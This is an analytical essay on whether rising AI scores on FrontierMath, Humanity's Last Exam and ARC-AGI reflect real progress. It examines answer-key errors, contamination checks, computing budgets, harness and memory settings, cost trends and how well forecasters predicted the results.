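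Wrong keys also made the models look more overconfident than they were. Phan and colleagues had reported that models often gave wrong answers with high confidence. Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections, because many of its confident answers had been right.

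### The FrontierMath correction of June 2026

FrontierMath had even more errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and began a full human review.

On June 12 it released a corrected version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%.

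| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The order of the models stayed much the same, but all scores were higher, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

If E is the share of faulty problems and A is the share of sound problems that a model can solve, its score will be roughly

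S = (1 − E) × A

as long as it gets no credit on the faulty ones. With 43% of the problems faulty, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 57% on the original Tiers 1–3.

GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 50% on these problems, but it may have solved nearly nine in ten of the problems without errors. This is an upper estimate, because the model may also have received credit on some flawed problems. For example, it could infer the intended question despite a misprint.

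The errors may also explain why models had together solved only 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 by October 2025, which is also 57%. Many of the remaining problems, which at the time seemed beyond the models, probably had no correct answer in the key. The two percentages may match exactly by coincidence, but the errors must have caused much of the apparent limit.

The old scores therefore understated what models could do in mathematics, so comparing an old score with a new one overstates how much the models improved. Epoch AI reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro on the original Tier 4, or 18 of the 48 private problems. Fable 5's 88% on the corrected version looks like an improvement of 50 points in a few months.

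The correction accounts for some of those points. If GPT-5.4 Pro had failed all seven of the removed problems, removing them would raise its score to 18 of 41, or 44%. If it could also solve all 12 corrected problems, having failed them before, it would reach 30 of 41, or 73%. In this extreme case, the correction would account for 35 of the 50 points and the better model for only 15, or about six problems. The true split is probably less extreme, and comparing both models on the corrected version would show it. Epoch AI found that the rankings are similar before and after the correction, which suggests that the order of the models was reliable even when the scores were not.

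Premise 4 is therefore partly false for both tests, but this gives the contamination objection little support, because wrong answer keys usually made the models' scores too low. The forecasters who expected slow progress had underestimated the models by even more than the original scores indicated.

### Matching a wrong answer

Wrong answers in a key can also reveal contamination, since a model that has memorised the key will repeat its mistakes. If a model has memorised half of the answers to Humanity's Last Exam and recites them, it should match at least half of the wrong ones.

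On the questions that Zhai and colleagues later changed, the models they tested matched the original answer key only 8% to 20% of the time. If those questions are typical, DeepSeek-V3.2 can have reproduced at most about 8% of the key from memory, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most about 20%. The real figures are probably lower, because some matches will be shared mistakes, and others will be on questions that were badly worded but had the right original answer.

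The limit applies only to recitation. A model might half remember an answer and use it to choose between two possibilities. It would then reject a remembered answer that was wrong and didn't fit its own reasoning but accept a right one, so contamination could still raise its score on sound questions. The test also doesn't cover models released since February 2026, whose developers have had longer to collect copies of the exam.

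Correcting an answer key should lower the score of a model that has memorized the original answers. But all the models in Zhai and colleagues' results gained about 30 to 40 points on the changed questions, and scores on FrontierMath also rose.

One of FrontierMath's public sample problems contained a wording error, so the answer in the key did not fit the problem as printed. Epoch AI found that several models had been answering 281718171540, which was correct for the misprinted problem and which they could not have got by reciting the key.

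## How the computing budget and the harness change a score

The way testers run a test can also change the score, even when every question is sound and secret. One version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% or 88% on ARC-AGI-1, depending on how much computing it used. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% or almost 100% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on what it could remember between moves. Neither difference is due to contamination. But premise 4 is that scores rose because the models improved, and a bigger computing budget or better software could raise scores without any improvement in the model.

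### One attempt, the best of many, and a vote

A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so it may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Suppose it has a chance p of solving a question. If the tester gives it k independent attempts and counts the question as solved when any of them is right, its chance of success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Counting any success in ten attempts therefore makes the score about eight times as high without any improvement in the model.

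The gain is usually smaller on a real test, because some questions are harder than others. If the model has a 10% chance on half of the questions and no chance on the rest, it still averages 5% on a single attempt. Ten attempts would then raise its score to only 33%, and no number of attempts could raise it above 50%.

Counting the best of many attempts also requires a way to tell which attempt was right. In programming and formal mathematics, a computer can often check this, so a model that succeeds once in ten attempts can be very useful. Without such a check, the user would have ten answers and no way to choose between them. Epoch AI's count of 165 FrontierMath problems that models had solved at least once is a best-of-many figure, so it doesn't measure how reliably any one model could solve them.

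A system can also produce many samples and choose one answer without seeing the answer key. Google did this with Minerva by taking the most common of 64 answers. This kind of voting works well when the model's wrong answers are scattered, because the right answer can then win with far less than half the votes. It fails when the model keeps making the same mistake.

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. On 40 of them, it has a 30% chance of being right each time it tries one, and its wrong answers are all different. On another 20, it also has a 30% chance, but it gives the same wrong answer half the time. It can never solve the other 40.

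| How the tester counts | Expected score |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 18% |
| Best of ten attempts | 58% |
| Most common answer from very many samples | 40% |

All three scores are accurate, but a reader who compares one model's 18% with another's 58% could see progress where there is none. The voting score is a fair measure of the whole system, because a user could run the same vote. The best-of-ten score is fair only if the user can check the answers.

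ARC-AGI's puzzles allow a little of both, since a system can generate any number of candidate answers before it submits its two attempts.

### The o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1

o3 is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out a long chain of private reasoning before it answers. In December 2024 ARC Prize tested a preview of it on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, at two settings that OpenAI chose.

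| Samples per task | Tokens for all 100 tasks | Score | Estimated cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33.5 million | 75.7% | $27 |
| 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 87.5% | $4,560 |

o3 used about 172 times as much computing at the larger setting as at the smaller one. Each sample was about 56,000 tokens long at both settings, so the extra computing went into more samples rather than longer ones. The extra samples cut o3's failure rate roughly in half, from 24.3% to 12.5%.

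On each task, o3 had to narrow its 1,024 samples down to two answers without knowing which were right, so the 87.5% is not a best-of-1,024 score. OpenAI did not explain how o3 chose the two answers. Chollet guessed that a second model judged the samples.

Most of the improvement over earlier models did not depend on the larger budget. GPT-4o scored 5%, and o3 scored 75.7% with six samples, although even those six used 335,000 tokens per task. Chollet argued that no amount of extra computing would have brought GPT-4 to that level. But ARC-AGI-1 was easier to solve by brute force than its design suggests. By Chollet's account, enumerating possible rules could have solved up to 50% of the tasks years earlier, and a large combination of low-budget competition programs reached 81% on the private set.

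The benefit of extra samples is also evidence against memorisation, because a model that had memorised the solution to a puzzle shouldn't need 1,024 attempts at it. Even with that many, o3 failed 8.5% of the public evaluation tasks, whose answers had been on the web for five years. It might still have memorised parts of some answers and used the extra samples to fill in the rest, but that is a much weaker form of contamination than the objection usually assumes.

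### Three prices for the same run

OpenAI never sold the preview, so ARC Prize had to estimate its cost from the prices of other models. It first used the price of o1, which put the six-sample run at about $20 per task. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, which was ten times as high. In December 2025 it switched again, to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens.

ARC Prize's table still has one row at the March price of about $600 per million tokens ($66,772 for 111 million). At that rate, the six-sample run cost about $201 per task and the 1,024-sample run about $34,200. The estimate for the larger run therefore fell from $34,200 to $4,560 per task, although the computing did not change.

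The choice of price affected whether o3 qualified for the public leaderboard, which had a limit of $10,000 per run. At o3-pro's price the six-sample run cost $2,680, but at o1-pro's price it would have cost about $20,100. Token counts are a better record of what o3 used, though a token takes more computing on a large model than on a small one.

### The version that OpenAI released

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored well below the preview's 75.7%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, on the same 100 semi-private tasks. The medium run returned only 93 answers, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been only 60%.

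At the high setting, o3 returned 37 answers and got 82% of them right. ARC Prize warned against using this figure because answers to the easier tasks tended to come back first. Counting the 63 missing answers as wrong would lower the score to about 30%, so a decision about how to score timeouts could have changed the result by more than 50 points.

OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, with less computing available. OpenAI had also adapted the released version for chat and given it the ability to read images. It had trained the preview directly on ARC-AGI, but not the released version. A sceptic could therefore attribute the released version's lower score to the lack of ARC-AGI training, and a supporter to the smaller computing budget, but these results don't show how much each contributed.

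Customers in 2025 could not buy the system that scored 87.5%, so its score overstates what they could use. The released model scored 53%, which was still about ten times GPT-4o's score, so the difference matters less for judging progress.

### o3 on FrontierMath

A similar disagreement arose over o3's score on FrontierMath. OpenAI announced 25.2% in December 2024, but Epoch AI measured about 10% when it tested the released model in April 2025.

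Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI may have used more computing or a more powerful harness. A harness is the software that sets what a model can remember during a test, which tools it has and how it submits its answers. OpenAI had said in December that it used a lot of computing to get its figure, and its chart also included a lower score, close to the one Epoch AI later found.

The two organisations also used different sets of problems. OpenAI tested o3 on an earlier collection of 180, and Epoch AI tested it on a later one of 290. But this can't explain the whole difference in scores. OpenAI's score of 25.2% means o3 solved about 45 problems. If those were all in the later collection, and o3 had solved them again but failed every new problem, its score would have been about 16%, not 10%.

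ARC Prize had learned that the released model was also different from the one OpenAI had tested in December. So at least one other cause must have contributed, but the published scores don't show how much was due to the budget, the harness or the version. These explanations neither require nor rule out that OpenAI trained on the problems. Its later models' results on the problems Epoch AI held back are better evidence on that question.

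### Whether companies can buy a score

ARC Prize's revised estimate puts the cost of OpenAI's larger run at $456,000 for 100 puzzles that people would solve for about $5 each. Almost all of that money went toward the last 12 points. One can object that OpenAI bought the record. If a rich company can do that whenever it wants, an early success may be due more to its willingness to spend than to its model's ability.

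This objection is partly right. The 87.5% did not show that AI could do such work economically in 2024, and anyone who compared it with a cheap run of an older model would have overestimated the progress. However, spending more produces a high score only if the model can turn the extra computing into right answers. The price of a given score also tends to fall quickly, so a record score often becomes cheap to match a year or two later.

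In December 2025 ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for $11.64 per task. A year earlier, the o3 preview had scored 87.5% at about 390 times the price.

In the offline competition, Yi-Chia Chen's program scored 91.25% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 with the equivalent of at most 12 minutes on one graphics processor per task. If such a processor rents for less than a dollar an hour, each task cost under 20 cents to run, excluding development costs.

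Prices have fallen on other tests too. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. For example, a score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025, and within 18 months it cost 0.04 cents. That 750-fold fall is far larger than the 47-fold fall that the average rate would produce in 18 months.

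At the average rate, $4,560 would become about $350 after one year and $27 after two. The price on ARC-AGI-1 fell much faster, partly because the o3 preview was an inefficient starting point. It had already reached 75.7% at $27 per task, so most of the $4,560 paid for a fairly small improvement.

Falling prices are also weaker evidence than they look, because developers may have made a score cheaper by training on more puzzles of the same kind. A small model with a lot of this training can match a large one without it, and ARC Prize believes that the leading models have had such training. The fall in price is therefore good evidence that high scores don't need absurd budgets, but it doesn't show that they can be reached without heavy preparation.

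### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

ARC-AGI-3 penalises one kind of brute force by counting moves. Each game has several levels on a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square, though many games use only some of these controls. There are no instructions, so the player has to try things, notice what changes and work out what counts as winning.

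The first level is easy enough that a player may win it by luck. Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize checked that a program pressing buttons at random would win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

The score for a completed level is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number a typical successful person took. To find h, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed the level by their number of actions and takes the one in the middle. If that person needed 10 actions and the model also needed 10, the model scores 100%. If it needed 20 it scores 25%, and if it needed 50 it scores 4%. ARC Prize stops the model once it has used five times the human median.

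Levels that the model doesn't complete score zero, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A model that completes the first three levels in as many actions as a human gets 6/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions on each, it gets 10%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

A model can therefore succeed often and still score low. One that won every level of every game would score about 11% if it took three times as many actions as people did. Penalizing extra actions is defensible, since ARC Prize wants to measure how efficiently a model learns, but it makes the scores hard to compare with those on ordinary tests.

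ARC Prize's frequent claim that people can solve 100% of the games reflects a best-of-ten result, not a typical person's score. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game was eligible if at least two of them finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

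This formula doesn't count thinking between moves, so a model can use more tokens to make fewer mistakes. But it can't try a thousand sequences of buttons and submit the one that worked.

### What GPT-5.6 Sol could remember

When ARC Prize launched the games in March 2026, no leading model scored above 1%. ARC Prize tested the models with a deliberately simple harness. The model saw the current grid, received a short instruction to play and win, and replied with an action. It had no tools, and only the text of its replies carried over to later turns.

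ARC Prize wanted to measure how a general model handles an unfamiliar task, not how much human ingenuity had gone into a harness for that task. It had seen a harness from Duke University raise Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0.0% to 97.1%, while the score on another game stayed at 0.0%. ARC Prize took this as evidence that a harness made for some games does not help with others.

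The Duke researchers had worked on three public games. Their harness carried over to the game with the 97.1% result, which was not one of those three, but it did not carry over to every other game.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in July 2026, a surprisingly low result for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI examined its play and blamed two features of the harness. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had access to its earlier moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not to the plans and guesses behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

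A grid has 4,096 squares, so 175,000 characters hold about 42 grids. Some levels take a person 50 actions, so Sol could lose access to the first screens of a level before finishing it, and to earlier levels long before the end of the game. After each move, it had only a few notes and the most recent screens to work from.

OpenAI then used its own programming interface, with two settings it also uses in its products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next. The other, called compaction, summarises a conversation when it grows too long instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens because it no longer had to work out the game again on every turn.

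The improvement applies only to the public games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but Opus 5's score is from the semi-private games. We can't easily convert one score into the other. ARC Prize's launch paper describes the private games as harder than the public ones, but ARC Prize now says the opposite in its testing policy. Sol did better on the public games under the official harness, which is consistent with the paper.

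OpenAI argued that testers should run a model the way its developer trained it and customers use it. ARC Prize's aim of giving people and models the same test supports this, because human players remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and nobody would expect a person to play well without that ability.

According to The Decoder, Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but considered general settings fair if every customer could use them. He conceded that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons uneven, but thought this acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost.

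Custom software can make a score almost meaningless. ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a much more serious system, in which the model writes a program that simulates the game and uses it to plan moves. But they also reran every game that had scored below 80% with another model and kept the higher score, a form of best-of-two that only someone who can see the scores can use. Their result with GPT-5.6 Sol, which they reran at a higher reasoning setting, was 95.35%.

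Custom systems can also do well on hidden games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition, which uses private games, with a score of 72.56%. But the designers may have built a lot of knowledge about this kind of game into their program, and ARC Prize wants to keep such knowledge out of its scores for general models.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses the company's own memory features, which compact long conversations and preserve the model's private reasoning between moves in a form ARC Prize can't read. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses on the semi-private games.

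| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the standard harness, increasing Astra's thinking effort per turn from medium to max raised its score by 24 points. The run also cost less, because Astra needed fewer moves. The gains shrank with each increase in effort, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* likewise notes that scores typically level off as thinking time grows.

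With the adapter, the reasoning setting hardly mattered. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. On runs where Astra solved the game under both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and was about 3.7 times as fast. Under the standard harness, much of Astra's reasoning probably reconstructed what it had already worked out a move earlier.

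Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that, with the adapter at max effort, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

The 99.9% run was expensive, at about $342 for each of the 55 games in the semi-private set. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or roughly $20 per game at most. Both of Astra's best runs also exceeded ARC Prize's $10,000 limit for a single run.

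### Whether either score is an overstatement

Astra's 62.7% measures how well the model plays when it can remember only what it writes in its notes. The score doesn't overstate what Astra can do, and it probably understates how well the model plays in normal use. It is still useful because every company's model gets the same interface and ARC Prize can read the notes.

The 99.9% is also an accurate description of how Astra performs on these 55 games with OpenAI's memory features. The adapter contains no strategies for playing them, and any developer can use the same features. OpenAI chose the best of several settings, but the others in the table scored at least 98.4%, so the choice added at most 1.5 points. TNW reports that an early draft of OpenAI's announcement gave 98.6%, which matches the score at the max setting.

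Comparing scores from different harnesses overstated Astra's improvement over Sol. OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% when it launched Astra, and many reports compared that with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits that its own coverage made this comparison. With the standard harness for both models, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of about 55 points instead of 92.

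The better model may account for more than those 55 points of the improvement. The new settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games. If they had done the same on the semi-private games, Sol would have scored about 22%, which is about 77 points below the 99.9% Astra scored with similar memory features. This is a rough estimate, but the better model accounts for most of the increase in either comparison.

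The harness can also change which model looks best. The table compares later models on ARC-AGI-3. Two of the adapter scores come from Faisal, and the third, for Claude Fable 5.2, comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* doesn't name the harness, but the score is so far above the model's standard score that it is presumably an adapter score too.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
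| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points under the standard harness but trails GPT-6.2 Astra by about 2 with the adapters. Gemini 4 Argon is 31 points behind Fable 5.2 under the standard harness, but the two are almost level with the adapters. Some models may be better at writing useful notes, while others depend more on private reasoning that the standard harness discards.

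Premise 4 therefore holds only if the budget and the harness stay the same, or if someone measures their effect. OpenAI's higher figures for o3 came partly from generous budgets, and the jump from 7.8% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 came partly from a change of harness. But a harness that discards a model's reasoning makes the model's score too low, just as a wrong answer key does. For most of 2026, the official ARC-AGI-3 scores probably made the leading models look worse at these games than they were.

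## How fast the hidden tests were passed, and what forecasters had expected

Premise 3 is that scores on ARC-AGI, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam rose quickly. How quick the rise looks depends on whether we compare it with progress on public benchmarks, where leaked answers could have helped, or with what forecasters expected when the tests were new.

### From launch to the latest scores

The table covers general-purpose models and leaves out programs built for the ARC Prize competition. Most of the latest scores come from OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, which also lists Anthropic's results. "With tools" means the model could use aids such as web search.

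| Test | Launch | Best score around launch | First score of about 50% or more | High score and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | GPT-4o still at 5% in 2024 | December 2024 (o3 preview) | 98.5% (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Single digits | December 2025 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 95.0% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 1% | September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | 81.2% with the standard harness (Claude Fable 5.2), 100% with the company's own memory features (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
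| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | No more than 2% | March 2026 (GPT-5.4 Pro, original version) | 87% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026, corrected version) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | June 2026 (corrected version) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, corrected version) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | About 8% | By mid-2026, with tools | 65.0% with tools (Claude Fable 5.1) |

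ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before a general model solved half of the semi-private puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 lasted about nine months and ARC-AGI-3 about six.

The record on Tier 4 of FrontierMath rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 13% in October, 31% in January 2026 and 38% in March. In June, after Epoch AI had corrected the problems, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. A model might have passed 50% months earlier if the answer key had been right.

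GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems, or 97.6%. The Chinese technology site QbitAI (量子位) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that the model also solved the only problem that no AI had previously solved. Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, had seen earlier models use numerical shortcuts to avoid the intended work, but he found Astra's solution fairly close to the intended one.

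AI models are taking longer to pass Humanity's Last Exam than the other recent tests. Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% with tools, and GPT-6 Astra, which did better than Fable 5.1 on Tier 4, scored 57.2%. The exam's faulty questions account for part of the shortfall.

### Comparison with two public benchmarks

If contamination were the main source of progress, scores should rise faster on public benchmarks than on hidden tests of similar difficulty.

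The best score on MATH rose from 6.9% to 50.3% in about 16 months and reached 94.8% after about three and a half years. On FrontierMath, the best score also took about 16 months to reach 50% on Tiers 1–3, and it rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months on Tier 4. Scores therefore rose at least as fast on the hidden tests as on MATH. But the models of 2025 used far more computing power than those of 2022, so a better comparison would use two tests over the same period.

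Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives scores for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 public programming tasks, at the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Scores rose from 55.0% to 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and from 2.0% to 40.7% on FrontierMath.

Comparing the gains in points would be unfair to SWE-bench Verified, because it started much nearer the top. One way to adjust for this is to use the odds,

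odds = p / (1 − p)

where p is the share of questions the model gets right. At 50% the odds are 1, meaning one right answer for each wrong one. On SWE-bench Verified the odds rose from 1.22 to 4.24, about 3.5-fold. On FrontierMath they rose from 0.02 to 0.69, about 34-fold.

Most of the FrontierMath gain came with o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 with scores of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and about 24% on FrontierMath. From those scores, the odds rose 1.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified and 2.2-fold on FrontierMath, so they still rose faster on the hidden test, but by a much smaller margin. These starting points are less reliable, because the 71.7% counted the best of five attempts and OpenAI had measured the 24% itself.

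This is the opposite of what the contamination objection predicts. OpenAI later gave up SWE-bench Verified because leading models could reproduce some of its solutions. Faulty tasks may have slowed progress on SWE-bench Verified at high scores. Epoch AI puts its error rate at between 5% and 10%, but FrontierMath's was much higher. A bigger weakness of the comparison is that models may have improved at different rates in programming and mathematics.

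A second comparison uses Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions and answers anyone can download. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38.3% on it, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026). The same model scored 38% on Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, where Google had only the published samples. The best scores at launch were about 8% on the exam and 2% on FrontierMath, so scores had not risen more on the public test. This is only a rough check, because the tests cover different subjects and both had many wrong answers.

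### Who made the forecasts

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes an online survey about the year 2025 that AI Digest, a publisher of AI explainers, ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. Most of the 421 respondents heard of it through social media or AI Digest's newsletter. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the group was much more optimistic about AI progress than the general public.

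The Forecasting Research Institute assembled a more conventional panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked them about FrontierMath in mid-2025, when the best score the experts were shown was 19%.

Smaller groups made forecasts on the websites Metaculus and Manifold. Metaculus members answered *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025), which was about Humanity's Last Exam, and *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*. Manifold users bet play money on *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* and *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*.

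| Question | Forecasters | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey, winter 2024–25, 353 answers | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Metaculus, early forecast, 15 people | 65.7% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Metaculus, last forecast, 22 people | 42.4% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, end of 2025 | Murphy and colleagues, mid-2025 | 31% | 40.7% |
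| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, end of 2027 | Same panel | 55% | 87% by June 2026, corrected version |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, end of 2030 | Same panel | 75% | 87% by June 2026, corrected version |
| Year FrontierMath reaches 80% | Manifold, around the end of 2024, 41 traders | 2026 most likely (41%) | 2026, corrected version |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, end of 2026 | Manifold, spring 2026, 33 traders | Median about 68% | 97.6% by September 2026, corrected version |
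| Humanity's Last Exam, end of 2025 | Metaculus, early forecast, 14 people | 64.6% | About 38% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, end of 2025 | Metaculus, later forecast, 54 people | 51.9% | About 38% |
| ARC-AGI-2, before September 2026 | Metaculus, 2026, 143 people | 91% | 92.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey, 378 answers | 88% | 80.9% |

### FrontierMath forecasts

The median FrontierMath prediction from AI Digest's forecasters was almost exactly right because it combined forecasts that were too low with others that were too high. The o3 result announced in December 2024 led people to raise their forecasts. Epoch AI found that the median was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it.

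*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that o3's score shocked even Elliot Glazer, who led the work on FrontierMath. Glazer expected a model that good to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the author's own trials, the smaller o3-mini, which had a similar FrontierMath score in OpenAI's tests, did not solve a single recent Olympiad problem.

Some forecasts for 2025 predicted faster progress than occurred. Epoch AI gave eight teams of strong students and specialists four and a half hours to solve 23 FrontierMath problems. The teams averaged 19%, slightly below the 22% scored by OpenAI's o4-mini. After adjusting for the difficulty of the full benchmark, Epoch AI estimated the human level at 30% to 50% and expected models to clearly exceed it by the end of the year. Models ended the year in the middle of that range.

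When Epoch AI reviewed the 2025 forecasts, it wondered why the final score had not been much higher, since even 75% had seemed reasonable. It had not yet discovered that 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 had errors. If models got no credit on those, a score of 40.7% meant solving about 71% of the sound problems. The forecasters who expected 65% or 75% overestimated the score, but they may have been close to right about the models' mathematical ability. By the same reasoning, the median forecast of 40% was accurate partly because the flawed problems, which nobody had allowed for, lowered the score.

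The expert panel underestimated progress even over a few months. Three quarters of its members gave a median forecast of 37.5% or less for the end of 2025, but the result was 40.7%. Still, the typical expert gave a one in four chance of a score above 41.3%.

Their longer forecasts were much further off. The experts expected 75% by the end of 2030, and the public expected 50%. Fable 5 scored 87% in June 2026, four and a half years earlier. Correcting the problems contributed to that score, but GPT-5.4 Pro had already reached about 50% on the original problems in March 2026, close to what the experts expected for the end of 2027.

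The optimistic experts pointed out that reasoning models were new and that a computer can check the answers to many mathematical problems, which makes it easy to reward a model for correct ones. They also expected AI companies to produce all the training material they needed. The pessimists thought that good mathematical data was scarce, that the quickest gains were over, or that language models only copied patterns and would never be good at complex mathematics. The optimists' expectations were much more accurate on FrontierMath.

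The panel made a similar mistake about programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% in 2026 on the hard part of the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro. The institute wrote soon afterwards that recent results suggested this was a substantial underestimate.

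Mathematicians who saw the problems at the start also underestimated how quickly AI would solve them. Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal, thought AI might not be able to solve the hardest problems in Tier 3 for several years, 量子位 reports. Fable 5 scored 87% overall 19 months after the benchmark's launch. Tier 3 makes up about 40% of the main set, so even if Fable 5 solved every problem in the two easier tiers, it must have solved at least about two thirds of Tier 3.

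Epoch AI had warned on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades. Within 14 months, AI had solved all the problems that remained after the correction.

In spring 2026, after two years of rapid progress, traders on Manifold still gave only a 4% chance that a model would score 90% or more on Tier 4 by the end of the year. A score of 90% was out of reach until Epoch AI fixed or removed the faulty problems. The market's rules allowed for an updated test of comparable difficulty, but traders could hardly have known how many errors an audit would find. Even so, their median forecast of about 68% was roughly 30 points below the result.

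### Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI

Forecasters mostly expected faster progress on Humanity's Last Exam than occurred. Phan and colleagues, who created it, thought it plausible that a model would score above 50% by the end of 2025. In Manifold's market *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025?*, 55 traders put the chance of such a score at 55%. At the start of February 2026, the best score on the organisers' dashboard was 38.3%.

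Errors in the exam's answer key probably misled these forecasters too. Gemini 3 Pro scored 48.2% on the corrected text questions, so Phan and colleagues' expectation would have been nearly right for a corrected exam.

The next forecast is still open. In February 2026, the first forecasters on Good Judgment Open gave a 34% chance that the top score on December 18 would be between 50% and 55%, 45% that it would be between 55% and 65%, and 21% that it would be between 65% and 75%. Only scores on the organisers' dashboard count, so Fable 5.1's 65.0% with tools doesn't settle the question.

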